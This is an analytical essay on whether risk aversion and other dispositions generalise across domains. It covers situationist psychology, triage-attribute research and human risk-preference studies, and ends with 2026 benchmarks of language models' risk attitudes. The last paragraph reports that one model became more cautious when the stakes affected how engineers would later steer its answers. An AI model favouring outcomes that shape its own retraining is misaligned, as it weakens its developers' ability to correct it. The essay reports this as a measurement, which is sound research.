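Doris relies heavily on experiments in which small changes had large effects. In one, 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. Webber notes, however, that repetitions of this experiment gave wildly different results. In another, theology students came across a person slumped in a doorway, and 63% of those who thought they were early stopped to help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry.

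These results are weaker evidence for local traits than they appear. Each student met the person in the doorway only once, so we can't tell whether the students who stopped when early would also have been the most likely to stop when late. Hurrying made students less likely to stop on average, but this could happen even if behavior in the two conditions were perfectly correlated. The honesty and camp studies each followed the same children through several situations, so they test for local traits more directly.

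Webber's own reply is that Doris treats a trait as a link between a stimulus and an act. For Webber, a trait is a disposition to feel an inclination of a certain strength, which a stronger inclination can override. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, about 65% of volunteers gave what they believed were shocks of up to 450 volts when the experimenter told them to continue. Many showed severe strain, which suggests that they felt compassion and overrode it. When someone posing as another volunteer gave the instructions, only 20% went up to 450 volts. Similarly, the medic might enjoy risk everywhere, but at work her concern for her patients might outweigh that enjoyment.

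Rachana Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), objects that the situationist experiments test for stereotyped behaviour without considering how people reason. A medic who risks her own life but not a patient's may believe that she has the right to risk only her own, in which case her behaviour is consistent with her reasoning.

Both replies are plausible, and both make traits harder to measure. A probe records only a person's choices, so it can't detect an inclination that a competing one always outweighs. Researchers would need some other sign of it, such as hesitation, or a situation in which the competing inclination is absent.

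Local traits have a similar problem. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Doris's *Lack of Character* objects that he never satisfactorily explains what counts as one situation. The medic's local trait could be caution with patients, with patients in hospital, or with patients under ten. If researchers can redraw the boundary after seeing the results, they can make local traits fit any results. "Medical", "disaster", "military" and "everyday" are also categories that an observer imposes, and a person's dispositions may divide along different lines.

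More recent evidence fits neither extreme. Markowitz (2021) gave 114 people a chance to cheat for gain in situations that either encouraged or discouraged it. Personality and situation both predicted cheating, and the effects of personality differed between situations. Data from a separate sample of 5,757 people supported the result.

### What would count against invariance

Cohn and colleagues illustrate invariance with a medic high on volume of life who turns to the most critical casualties once enough lives are safe. This is in effect an if-then profile, and it may well describe some medics. But the same paper's scoring guide counts a focus on the most severely injured person, "regardless of broader impact", as low volume of life. If the probes after the switch follow that guide, the medic will look like a high scorer early on and a low scorer later. She might avoid the low score because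 of the words "regardless of broader impact", but only if the scoring takes into account how many people she has already saved.

The claim that a medic prefers to maximize expected survivors can be tested once someone states what that preference requires. Suppose that treatment raises the survival chances of three moderately injured casualties by 0.4 each, and those of one critical casualty by 0.2. A medic with this preference would treat the three first, so switching to the critical casualty after the third patient is consistent with the claim. Switching after the second, with time for only one more patient, would give up 0.2 expected lives and count against it. So would a medic's behavior if she kept tending the three after they were stable, while the critical casualty could still benefit from treatment.

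This test is hard to apply because "enough" is vague. If two saved lives can be enough, the early switch also fits her preference. If "enough" means however many she had saved when she switched, no observation could show that she lacks the preference. Researchers would have to estimate her threshold from one set of probes and then predict when she switches in another. They would also need to know how likely she thinks each casualty is to survive, because a medic who overrates the critical patient's chances will switch early by mistake. The injury severity scores that Cohn and colleagues added to their third study would help with this.

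Researchers should also consider a rival explanation with different predictions. Perhaps she switches when the critical patient screams, or after ten minutes with the others. They could vary the screaming and the time while keeping the number of lives saved fixed. If her choice depended on the screaming, she might still have a stable disposition, but it would not be a preference for saving the most lives.

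A simpler test would be to give the same medics equivalent probes some months later. Cohn and colleagues list change in profiles over time as a topic for future research, so they have not yet established that profiles are stable even within triage. Invariance across domains is a stricter requirement, because a medic's rule about switching would also have to predict whom she rescues from a flood.

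### When the situation leaves no room

Psychologists call a situation strong when nearly everyone interprets it the same way and knows what they are expected to do. A red traffic light is one example, and a direct order from a commander is usually another. In a weak situation, people have to work out for themselves what to do, so their behavior depends more on their dispositions.

Strong situations can hide a general trait. Suppose that a hospital protocol is so clear that 95% of medics choose the cautious option on a ward probe, while a household probe splits the same medics evenly. Even if every medic who breaks the protocol also takes the risk at home, the correlation between the two choices is only

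(0.05 − 0.05 × 0.5) / √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.23

The protocol has removed most of the differences that the ward probe could have detected, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that medical and household caution are nearly separate.

Cohn and colleagues expect attributes to matter more in complex decisions, with high stakes and little time, than in simple ones, which they describe as having one correct answer, low stakes and ample time. This is only partly convincing, because the most important factor seems to be whether a rule settles the choice. Hospitals and armies write protocols largely because the stakes are high, and people show plenty of individuality in low-stakes decisions at home.

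The medic's caution may therefore come from her hospital's protocols. If so, she might treat patients the way she rides when a disaster suspends those protocols. An engineer who copied her ward decisions would in that case have copied the protocols, and would have no basis for predicting what she would do without them. People also differ in how closely they follow rules, which is roughly what protocol focus is meant to capture.

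DARPA's programme deliberately picks decisions that experts disagree on, and these mostly arise in weak situations. That is sensible for measurement, but the resulting scores may predict little in a unit with firm orders.

### Attributes that seem to belong to triage

Hu and colleagues relate continuing care to cognitive closure, which is the wish for a firm answer and discomfort with reopening a question. The link is possible, but duty could produce the same choices. When the team steered Llama 2 13B towards high continuing care in the ambulance scenario, the model justified keeping the robber by citing continuity of care and the duty to treat patients whatever their background, and did not mention any wish to settle the matter. Such explanations may not reveal what drove the answer, but this one shows that duty could easily explain it too.

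A medic's motive for continuing care determines which everyday behavior to compare it with. A medic who wants closure should also settle early on a diagnosis and resist changing the restaurant once the family has picked one. A medic with a strong sense of duty may do neither, but she should be slow to abandon a friend she has promised to help. Researchers could measure both tendencies alongside continuing care. If neither predicted it, continuing care might be a local trait, though it would still be useful in a triage system.

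McVay and colleagues' search or stay attribute overlaps with continuing care, since a medic who dislikes leaving current patients should score low on searching for new ones. A strong negative correlation between the two attributes would suggest that the two teams had given one attribute two names. The attributes could still differ, because the technician in the ambulance scenario knows the clerk is there, while a searcher may find nobody.

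Flat-hunting has a similar structure, because a person can take the flat on offer or keep looking. Psychologists study such choices as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. But a longer search for a flat doesn't endanger an injured person, and because of that difference, how people decide in one situation may not predict how they decide in the other. The only way to find out is to give the same people both kinds of problem.

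Personal safety, the extent to which people put their own safety first when they face danger during triage, seems easier to find in everyday life, but the resemblance can mislead. A medic who runs through gunfire to reach a casualty scores low on personal safety, either because she cares so much about the casualty or because danger does not bother her. Only the second reason would make her a reckless motorcyclist. A probe could distinguish between these reasons by offering her a dangerous shortcut that saves her a walk but does not help any patient. If she takes it, there is some reason to expect her to take risks on blind bends when she rides a motorcycle.

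## Risk aversion: its several meanings and how far it carries across domains in people

A person can be risk averse in at least five senses, which sometimes imply different choices. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, note that economists usually define risk as the variance of monetary outcomes, while psychologists and clinicians often mean behaviour that could do harm. A medic may avoid one kind of risk and accept the other, so a comparison of her triage and household decisions has to use one definition of risk.

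### Five meanings

In economic theory, a person is risk averse if their utility function, which gives the value of each outcome to them, is concave. This means that each extra unit adds less value than the one before. Such a person would rather have $50 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing, because the second $50 is worth less to them than the first. Under this definition, a person can be risk averse about one kind of outcome but not another. A medic who thinks that every life counts equally has a straight-line utility function for survivors, so she is risk neutral about lives even if she is risk averse about money.

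Hu and colleagues define risk aversion as a tendency to avoid uncertainty and to prefer actions whose expected outcomes vary less. For small gambles, a dislike of variance nearly coincides with concave utility, since

expected utility ≈ u(mean) + ½ u″(mean) × variance

where u″ is the curvature of the utility function, which is negative if the function is concave. The approximation can fail badly when the outcomes are far apart.

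Other people look only at the worst that could happen under each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Still others dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. They would rather bet on a coin they know is fair than on one that might be biased toward heads or tails.

In this invented example, a commander has to choose one of four plans for evacuating ten casualties. The last column uses one concave utility function, the square root of the number of survivors.

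| Plan | Possible numbers of survivors | Mean | Variance | Worst case | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 for certain | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 5 or 9, with even odds | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2.62 |
| C | 10 with a chance of 80%, otherwise 2 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 2 | 2.81 |
| D | 10 with a chance of perhaps 90%, otherwise 3 | 9.3 | 4.4 | 3 | 3.02 |

A commander who minimizes variance picks plan A, and one who avoids the worst case picks B. A commander who uses the square-root function and trusts the 90% estimate picks D. If she instead dislikes unknown odds and wants a plan that would still be good if the true chance were only 70%, she picks C, because the expected utility of D falls to 2.73 at that chance.

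Plan A is a strange choice, because B saves more people whatever happens. Hu and colleagues avoid this result by allowing a risk-averse person to accept only a "somewhat lower" expected value in return for less variation. They do not say how much lower, so two scenario authors could set different limits.

Clinical caution, the habit of treating or admitting a patient when in doubt, differs from all of these. Suppose that a patient with chest pain has a probability p of being in danger, and that missing an emergency is R times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Sending the patient home has an expected harm of p × R, and admitting the patient has an expected harm of 1 − p, so the doctor should admit when

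p > 1 / (1 + R)

Let R be how many times worse a doctor considers sending home a patient in danger than admitting one who is safe. A doctor with R = 9 admits patients whose probability of danger is above 10%, and a doctor with R = 99 admits them above 1%. The second doctor is more cautious only because she weighs the two harms differently. Neither doctor needs a concave utility function or a dislike of variance to behave this way. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* steers models with a ratio of this kind.

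Habitual clinical caution can even increase the danger to a patient. If a patient has a 0.5% chance of dying if sent home, and the invasive test that would settle the diagnosis kills 0.8% of such patients, a doctor who orders the test "to be safe" has chosen the more dangerous option. Concave utility cannot justify this choice, because when the only outcomes are survival and death, any utility function that ranks survival higher favours the option with the lower chance of death. The doctor may be avoiding a different risk, such as being blamed if a patient dies after being sent home.

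### The field-hospital scenario

One of Hu and colleagues' scenarios takes place at a field hospital, where an unexpected attack brings in six casualties. The medic has only a less experienced soldier to help. She can treat three patients herself, giving them a high chance of survival, and leave the others to the soldier, giving them a low chance. Or the two can treat all six together, switching between patients by urgency, giving each a moderate chance. Hu and colleagues label the first option high risk aversion and the second low.

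The scenario does not give any probabilities. Suppose that a high chance is 0.9, a low chance 0.1 and a moderate chance 0.5, and that one patient's survival does not affect another's. The expected number of survivors is then 3 under both options. The variance is the sum of p(1 − p) over the patients:

dividing the patients: 3 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

treating all six together: 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5

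The chance that at most one patient survives is about 2% if the medic divides the patients and 11% if she does not. Dividing them is therefore risk-averse if risk aversion means disliking variance in the number of survivors. It is also risk-averse if the term means having concave utility, because with these numbers any concave function of the number of survivors favours dividing the patients.

Someone who thinks about individual patients could easily reach the opposite answer. Dividing the patients leaves three of them with a 10% chance, whereas all six have at least a 50% chance if the medic and the soldier treat them together. Hu and colleagues write that a risk-averse person may prefer an action with less difference between its best and worst expected outcomes. If "outcomes" refers to individual patients' chances, the difference is 0.8 when the medic divides the patients and zero when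 she does not, so the labels should be reversed.

The conflict does not depend on the numbers chosen here. For n patients with survival chances pᵢ and an average chance p̄, and with independent outcomes,

variance = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

The first term is fixed once the expected number of survivors is fixed. The second measures how unequal the patients' chances are. In this scenario the variance is 1.5 − 0.96 = 0.54, and the whole reduction of 0.96 comes from inequality. A medic who strongly objects to unequal chances will therefore look like a risk seeker, whatever she thinks about variance. (Whether fairness requires equal chances is a separate question.)

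A medic who cares only about the total number of people saved could also choose the "high risk aversion" option. If "high", "moderate" and "low" mean probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, dividing the patients saves 3.3 people on average, while treating them together saves 3.

When Hu and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B towards high risk aversion, its output gave a reason of this kind. The answer was to divide the patients, as the label requires, because treating all six together would probably lower the overall survival rate through errors and inadequate care. The output did not compare how much the number of survivors might vary between the two options. The answer counts as a success for risk aversion, but that reason would suit utilitarianism better.

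The steering prompt may have added to the confusion. It calls for outcomes with a lower range of variation, but also for keeping "diverse response options" open. These two parts of the prompt support different answers in the field hospital, where treating everyone together keeps more options open because the medic can then turn to whoever gets worse. The prompt for low risk aversion is even harder to follow, because it calls for a "superior expected outcome, even if the total expected value is lower".

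A better probe would change the variance without changing any patient's chances. Suppose six patients must cross a dangerous area, and any vehicle has a 50% chance of getting through. The medic can send all six in one vehicle or each in a separate vehicle by a separate route. Every patient has a 50% chance either way, and the expected number of survivors is 3. With one vehicle, either all six survive or none do, so the variance in the number of survivors is 9, compared with 1.5 for separate vehicles. A preference for separate vehicles would be much clearer evidence that the medic dislikes variance.

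### Self-descriptions, activities and gambling tasks

Psychologists and economists have collected far more evidence on ordinary people than on medics. Frey and colleagues tested 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, who each spent a day completing 39 measures of risk taking. In 22 of these, people described their willingness to take risks, either generally or in areas such as health, driving and investment. Eight measures asked about actual activities, such as smoking and gambling. The other nine were behavioural tasks, most of which paid real money. In one, participants pump up a simulated balloon and decide when to stop.

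*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the largest synthesis so far, combines data from 33 long-running panels. Its analysis of whether measures agree with one another covers 356 measures and 460,333 people. The mean correlation between two measures was 0.17, but the averages depended heavily on the type of measure.

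| Pair of measures | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-descriptions | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Two reports of activities | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Measures of different types | 0.03 to 0.13 | about 0.1 or less |

Frey and colleagues then fitted a model with one general factor, which can affect every measure, and seven specific factors, each of which affects only some of them. Six of the specific factors correspond to health, finance, recreation, impulsivity, traffic and work, and the seventh to choices between lotteries. The general factor accounted for 61% of the explained variance. This figure sounds like strong support for a single disposition, but the whole model explained only 31% of the variance in the 39 measures. The general factor's share of all the variance is therefore

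0.61 × 0.31 ≈ 0.19

or 19%. The specific factors account for another 12%. The remaining 69% is a mixture of error and of whatever only a single measure captures.

The 19% is an average over very different measures. The general factor explained a good deal of the variance in several self-descriptions and reports of activities, but little or none in the behavioural tasks. The figure also depends on which measures the researchers include, and more than half of these were self-descriptions. When Frey and colleagues kept only the 13 measures most strongly linked to the factors, none of them behavioural tasks, the model explained 53% of the variance. The general factor accounted for half of that, or about 27% of the total.

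Short or noisy tests can hide a real link, but they do not seem to be the main explanation here. When 109 of the participants repeated the measures six months later, the average retest correlation was 0.68 for self-descriptions and 0.46 for behavioural tasks. The average correlation between the two types was 0.06, and correcting it for reliabilities of this size gives only

0.06 / √(0.68 × 0.46) ≈ 0.11

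Frey and colleagues corrected each correlation separately and still found a clear gap between behavioural tasks and the other measures. In Bagaïni and colleagues' analysis, reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how strongly measures correlated.

The general factor was very stable, with a retest correlation of 0.85. It might reflect a stable self-image, since people who think of themselves as daring may say so on every questionnaire. Frey and colleagues reply that the factor extends to reports of specific activities, and they cite research on the related trait of impulsivity. In that research, descriptions by people who knew the participants correlated about 0.5 with the participants' self-descriptions, but only about 0.1 with behavioural tasks. This makes it unlikely that self-image is the whole explanation. But reports of smoking or gambling are also questionnaire answers,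 so some of their agreement with the other answers could come from the shared method.

### Disagreement within a single domain

If triage and household scores hardly correlate, the change of domain may not be the reason, because risk tasks can correlate weakly even without one. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) analysed six of the behavioural tasks from the same 1,507 people. All six involved money and none had a story about health, work or leisure, yet the correlations between them ranged from only 0.06 to 0.34. The highest was between two tasks that both asked people to choose between money lotteries.

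Pedroni and colleagues also classified each person as risk averse or risk seeking on each task, by comparing their choices with those of someone who maximizes expected winnings. The share of risk seekers was zero in the balloon task and 79% in a card task. Only 13% of people had the same classification on all six tasks. When the results were shuffled between people at random, 9% still did, so most of this consistency came from tasks that led nearly everyone toward the same classification.

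The balloon task, in which people have to learn the odds, had some of the lowest correlations with the other tasks. When Pedroni and colleagues estimated people's risk preferences separately from their learning, the correlations stayed much the same, so the low correlations may not be evidence that dislike of unknown odds is a separate disposition. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct their preferences while doing a task, and that different tasks lead them to use different strategies.

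Two triage probes with different formats may therefore give results that differ almost as much as those from a triage probe and a financial one. A researcher comparing domains might conclude that medics have separate dispositions for patients and money, when their responses differ because one probe is a written dilemma and the other a lottery.

### When people see different risks

A medic who overtakes on blind bends may like danger, or she may think that overtaking is safer than it is. In *A Domain-Specific Risk-Attitude Scale* (2002), Weber, Blais and Betz separated these explanations with a questionnaire about financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social risks. People rate how likely they are to do something, such as go camping in the wilderness, and then rate how risky it is and how much they would gain from it. The researchers can then estimate

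likelihood of acting = a + b × expected benefit + c × perceived risk

where c is the person's attitude to risk as they see it.

Risk taking differed widely between domains, and few people were consistently cautious or bold. Weber, Blais and Betz attributed much of the difference to the risks and benefits people saw, and less to their attitude towards perceived risk. A person's behaviour could therefore vary by domain while that attitude stayed about the same.

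This leaves more room for a general disposition than raw behaviour suggests, but makes it harder to use. To predict the medic's decisions in a flood, an engineer would need to know how dangerous she thinks the current is as well as her value of c. Triage probes that give the survival chances partly solve this, although the medic may not believe the figures. The field-hospital scenario uses only words like "moderate", which people may read differently.

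### Insurance and pensions

Data on insurance and pensions avoid some weaknesses of questionnaires and laboratory tasks, because people live with the consequences of their choices. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, studied 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa. Each employee chose a level of health, drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance, and decided how to invest their pension contributions. Einav and colleagues ranked the employees by how much financial risk they accepted in each of the six choices, and compared the rankings.

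The rank correlations between insurance choices ranged from 0.17 to 0.59. The highest was between the two kinds of disability insurance, which are very similar products. People who expect to be ill might buy more of every kind of insurance without being more risk averse, so Einav and colleagues controlled for employees' predicted and actual claims. In one of their statistical models, this lowered the average correlation across all six choices only from 0.26 to 0.23. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as detailed demographic information did.

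The link to pensions was much weaker, with rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.06 between the investment choice and each insurance choice. It was somewhat stronger among older and better-paid employees and among those who adjusted their investments during the year, so poor understanding of the pension options may have weakened it. But the correlation with health insurance was still only 0.08 among employees who made such adjustments, so one financial choice barely predicted the other.

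Einav and colleagues also estimated that just over 30% of employees made choices that a single level of risk aversion could explain, after allowing everyone to be more cautious in some domains than in others. Some of these employees may have fitted the model by luck, and others may have failed to fit it because of a single careless choice, so the estimate does not show that 30% of people have a general disposition and the rest have none.

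In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) compared the deductibles households chose for car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of a loss that the household pays itself, so a cautious household chooses a low one. They rejected the hypothesis that households are equally risk averse in both contexts, and many households seemed more risk averse about their homes. If that difference were similar for everyone, a single disposition could still explain both choices, so it is important to allow for a shared shift when comparing domains.

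The result also depends on a model in which households know the true chance of a claim and maximize expected utility. A household that overestimates the chance of a burst pipe would choose a low home deductible without being especially risk averse. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, by Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, reviews alternatives to expected utility that economists have fitted to such data.

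Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared how households ranked in risk aversion across their choices of three property insurance deductibles and two limits on liability cover. The rankings were roughly stable across choices with stakes of the same magnitude, but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. If rankings change between small and large sums of a household's own money, there is little reason to assume that they stay the same between decisions about a household budget and decisions about the lives of six casualties.

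### Physicians and their patients

The most direct evidence linking general risk taking to medical decisions comes from the emergency department. In *Triage Decisions for Emergency Department Patients with Chest Pain* (1995), Pearson and colleagues gave physicians a short questionnaire about their general attitude to risk. Physicians who described themselves as avoiding risk admitted a larger share of their patients with chest pain than those who described themselves as taking risks.

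This suggests that some part of a person's general attitude to risk carries over to decisions about patients. However, the evidence concerns clinical caution, and we could not use it to predict which option a physician would choose in the field hospital. A chest-pain decision usually involves one patient at a time, so variance in the number of survivors hardly matters, and neither option is obviously unfair to another patient.

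It is also unclear whose risk the physicians were avoiding, because admission can protect the patient from a missed heart attack and the physician from a lawsuit. Researchers could separate these motives by studying decisions about patients for whom admission is more dangerous than discharge, such as a frail man who is likely to catch an infection on the ward. A physician who mainly fears blame might still admit him, while one who mainly fears for the patient should send him home. Physicians also differ in how well they can rule out a heart attack, so diagnostic skill, rather than risk aversion, could explain any difference in admission rates.

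Bagaïni and colleagues raise a similar problem with reports of everyday activities. A person who owns a car has more opportunity to drive dangerously, so the number of risky journeys they make depends on more than their willingness to take risks. Similarly, a physician's admission rate depends on which patients arrive during their shifts and how many beds are free. Probes avoid this problem by giving everyone the same case.

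None of the 14 domains in Bagaïni and colleagues' synthesis is about making decisions for patients. They range from smoking and driving to investment and insurance, and the occupational measures mostly cover risks to one's own career or at work. The synthesis therefore shows how weakly measures of personal risk taking agree with one another, but a medic's decisions for other people could be more or less closely connected to her personal risk taking than these figures suggest.

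### Which hypothesis fits best

Of the four hypotheses, the evidence best fits a general disposition combined with parts specific to each domain. If there were only one disposition, stable measures should correlate much more strongly than they do in Frey and colleagues' study or the synthesis. If the dispositions were entirely separate, correlations should be near zero, but self-descriptions correlate across many areas of life, and so do the insurance choices. Self-descriptions are also stable over six months, which counts against there being no stable disposition, although that remains plausible for some of the behavioural tasks.

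The evidence for stable domain-specific components is weaker than the evidence for a general one. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures agreed more when they covered the same domain, as we would expect if domain-specific components exist. But in Frey and colleagues' study, the specific factors had much lower retest correlations than the general factor, and the team suggests that the specific factors may partly reflect temporary states. Some of what looks like a trait specific to health or finance may therefore change within months.

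The general part is also too weak for one measure to predict another well. With a correlation of 0.17, someone one standard deviation more cautious than average on one measure should be only 0.17 standard deviations more cautious on another, and the first score accounts for about 3% of the variance in the second. Closely related decisions predict each other much better. Choices about the two kinds of disability insurance correlated at 0.59, so one accounts for about 35% of the variance in the other.

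VoxEU's *Risk attitudes are context specific* recommends that researchers who currently need to measure risk attitude use a procedure as similar as possible to the decision they are studying, and ideally more than one. Following this advice, an engineer building a flood-relief system would ask a medic about decisions involving boats and rising water, and treat her risk-aversion score from triage questions as at most a weak first guess.

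## Risk aversion in language models across triage, finance and navigation

Researchers can test whether a risk-aversion score carries over between domains more easily in language models than in people, because they can give one model hundreds of decisions and clear its memory after each. Two studies from 2026 did this, and both found more consistency than psychologists usually find in people. But this consistency could come from a general attitude to risk or from doing the same calculation every time, and the two explanations lead to different predictions about behavior outside the tests.

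### Separating reported danger from the choice

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six models and 100 people on three tasks. In the navigation task, both groups steered a drone across a grid with walls and an unseen wind. In triage, they followed a simulated patient's vital signs and assigned a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale of urgency. In the investment task, they saw recent prices for three assets and divided money among them.

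A model that gives a patient high priority may be cautious, or it may rate the patient as sicker than other models do. Sun and colleagues therefore asked the model to rate the danger from 0 to 100 in every trial and compared this rating with its choice, which they sorted into five categories from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). In triage, the category is the severity level the model chooses, since level 1 is the most urgent. For investments, the category depends mainly on the share of money in the most volatile asset. For the drone, it depends on how often the model moves up or down rather than forwards while the wind is blowing.

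Each model completed 100 trials per task under varying conditions. For each model and task, the team fitted an ordered logistic regression:

ln [P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θₖ − βx, for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

Y is the category of the choice and x is the danger rating divided by 100. The thresholds θₖ set how the language model would distribute its choices across the categories at zero danger. The slope β measures sensitivity, or how strongly the choices respond to reported danger. The estimates of β were negative, so the language models chose more cautiously as their danger ratings rose.

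The fitted equation gives an average category E(x) for each danger rating. The team's index of risk attitude is the area under this curve:

AUC = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

The index is the average of E(x) over the whole range of danger ratings. If a hypothetical model's average category, E(x), falls in a straight line from 5 at no danger to 1 at extreme danger, its index is 3. A model that goes from 4 to 1 has an index of 2.5, so it is more cautious at the same reported danger.

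The table ranks the six models on this index, with 1 as the most cautious.

| Model | Triage | Investment | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1.00 between triage and investment, which is perfect agreement, but 0.33 between navigation and either of the others, because Grok 4's position relative to all five other models flips, reversing 5 of the 15 pairs. Without Grok 4, the rankings agree perfectly across all three tasks. The order of the models' sensitivity, however, changed from task to task.

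### Other explanations for the ranking

Sun and colleagues treat Grok 4 as a single exception to a general pattern. Kendall's W, which measures how closely the three tasks agree in ranking the models, is 1.00 for the other five models but drops to 0.62 with Grok 4 included, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the pattern, because if each task ranked the models at random, all three would put some five of the six in the same order at most once in 2,400 times.

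Six models are too few to show how common such exceptions are, since one exception in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 60%. The exception is also large, because Grok 4 was cautious in triage but the boldest of the six models when piloting a drone.

The five models' consistency might also reflect something other than their attitudes to risk, such as how they rate danger. Suppose two models assign every patient the same severity level, but one habitually rates danger 20 points higher. That model will look bolder because its danger rating is higher for the same decision. If it rates danger higher in every task, it will consistently rank as bolder, even though the two models always make the same choices. Researchers could check this by having all the models decide from the same stated danger, such as a 30% chance that the patient will deteriorate within an hour.

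In triage, a model's danger rating also largely settles its choice, which leaves little room for risk aversion. The Emergency Severity Index reserves level 1 for patients who need an immediate life-saving intervention and level 2 for other high-risk cases. Levels 3 to 5 are for stable patients and depend on how many resources they will need. A model that rates a patient's danger at 95 and assigns level 1 has mostly applied a definition, so the curve may show how well it applies the index. This cannot fully explain the results, because the models rank in the same order when they invest, where the index doesn't apply. But it does weaken the triage score as a measure of risk aversion. Borderline patients, for whom the definitions allow two levels, would give a better test.

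In the navigation score, Sun and colleagues count moves up or down as corrections for the wind, but the wind pushes the drone left or right, so these moves cannot cancel it. Many of them probably take the drone around walls, in which case the score partly measures route-finding. The models also rated the drone's danger only after the flight, when they could see how many collisions they had had, whereas in the other two tasks they gave the rating when they made their choice. Either the scoring or the timing of the rating could have contributed to Grok 4's reversal.

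As with people, even a perfect ranking would not make scores from two tasks interchangeable. A manual defines category 3 in triage, while category 3 in investment is the middle group of the choices that people and models made. A model with an index of 2.5 in both tasks may therefore be more cautious in one than in the other.

The 100 human participants covered a much wider range of risk attitudes than the models did. Sun and colleagues suggest that training has pushed the models towards an average, which may be right. But some of the participants' spread in triage may come from an imperfect grasp of the severity scale, since they had about five minutes of training before each task. The models probably knew the scale well.

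### The certainty equivalent

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, avoided danger ratings by stating the odds. Their basic bet pays 20 tokens or nothing with even odds, so its mean is 10 tokens. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that someone finds exactly as good as the bet. It is 10 for a risk-neutral person, lower for a risk-averse one and higher for a risk seeker. In terms of a utility function u,

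u(certainty equivalent) = ½ u(20) + ½ u(0)

Someone with the square-root utility function from the evacuation example would have a certainty equivalent of 5 tokens, because √5 is half of √20.

The team offered models a choice between the bet and each sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, and asked each question 50 times. They fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the sure amount that a model would choose half the time. A model that always picks the option with the higher mean, and takes the sure amount when the means are equal, switches between 9 and 10 tokens, so its estimate is about 9.5, which counts as risk neutral in this test.

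Newer models came closer to this value. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions approached it less steadily, but by GPT-5.6 they too were within half a token of neutrality. Earlier work fits this trend. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini imitated survey respondents from four cities in lottery choices, and both models were more risk averse than the real respondents.

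Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is the main exception among the leading models. In one comparison, it was less stable than GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Over repeated runs of one prompt, the spread was 0.312 tokens for Opus 5 and at most 0.034 for the others. Changing which option came first moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens and did not move the others. Mikaelson and colleagues describe Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the other three models in this comparison, but that contradicts their own figures, which measure spread, so a higher number means less stability.

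### Stakes, beneficiaries and realistic domains

A model can be stable when the wording changes and still respond to the size of the stakes. Another test offered an even chance of a payoff 50% above or 50% below a mean that rose from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10 but valued an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at about $9.2 million. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued it at about $8.5 million, and Claude Sonnet 5 at about $7.6 million. The prompt stated the mean, so poor arithmetic cannot explain this caution. Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of the mean throughout, but in a separate set of bare bets it grew more cautious as the mean rose from $4 to $200. The form of the question therefore seems to affect how a model responds to stakes.

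The team also varied who would receive the tokens. Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and each of the five was at least as cautious for a person as for any other recipient. The table gives certainty equivalents in tokens for those five and for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
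| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

When the tokens stood for something, such as money for a person or extra processors for an AI, most models became more cautious with at least one combination of payoff and recipient. Opus 5's certainty equivalent fell by about half a token when the tokens stood for processors, and by a full token when they determined how strongly engineers would steer its later answers towards helpfulness. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of these changes.

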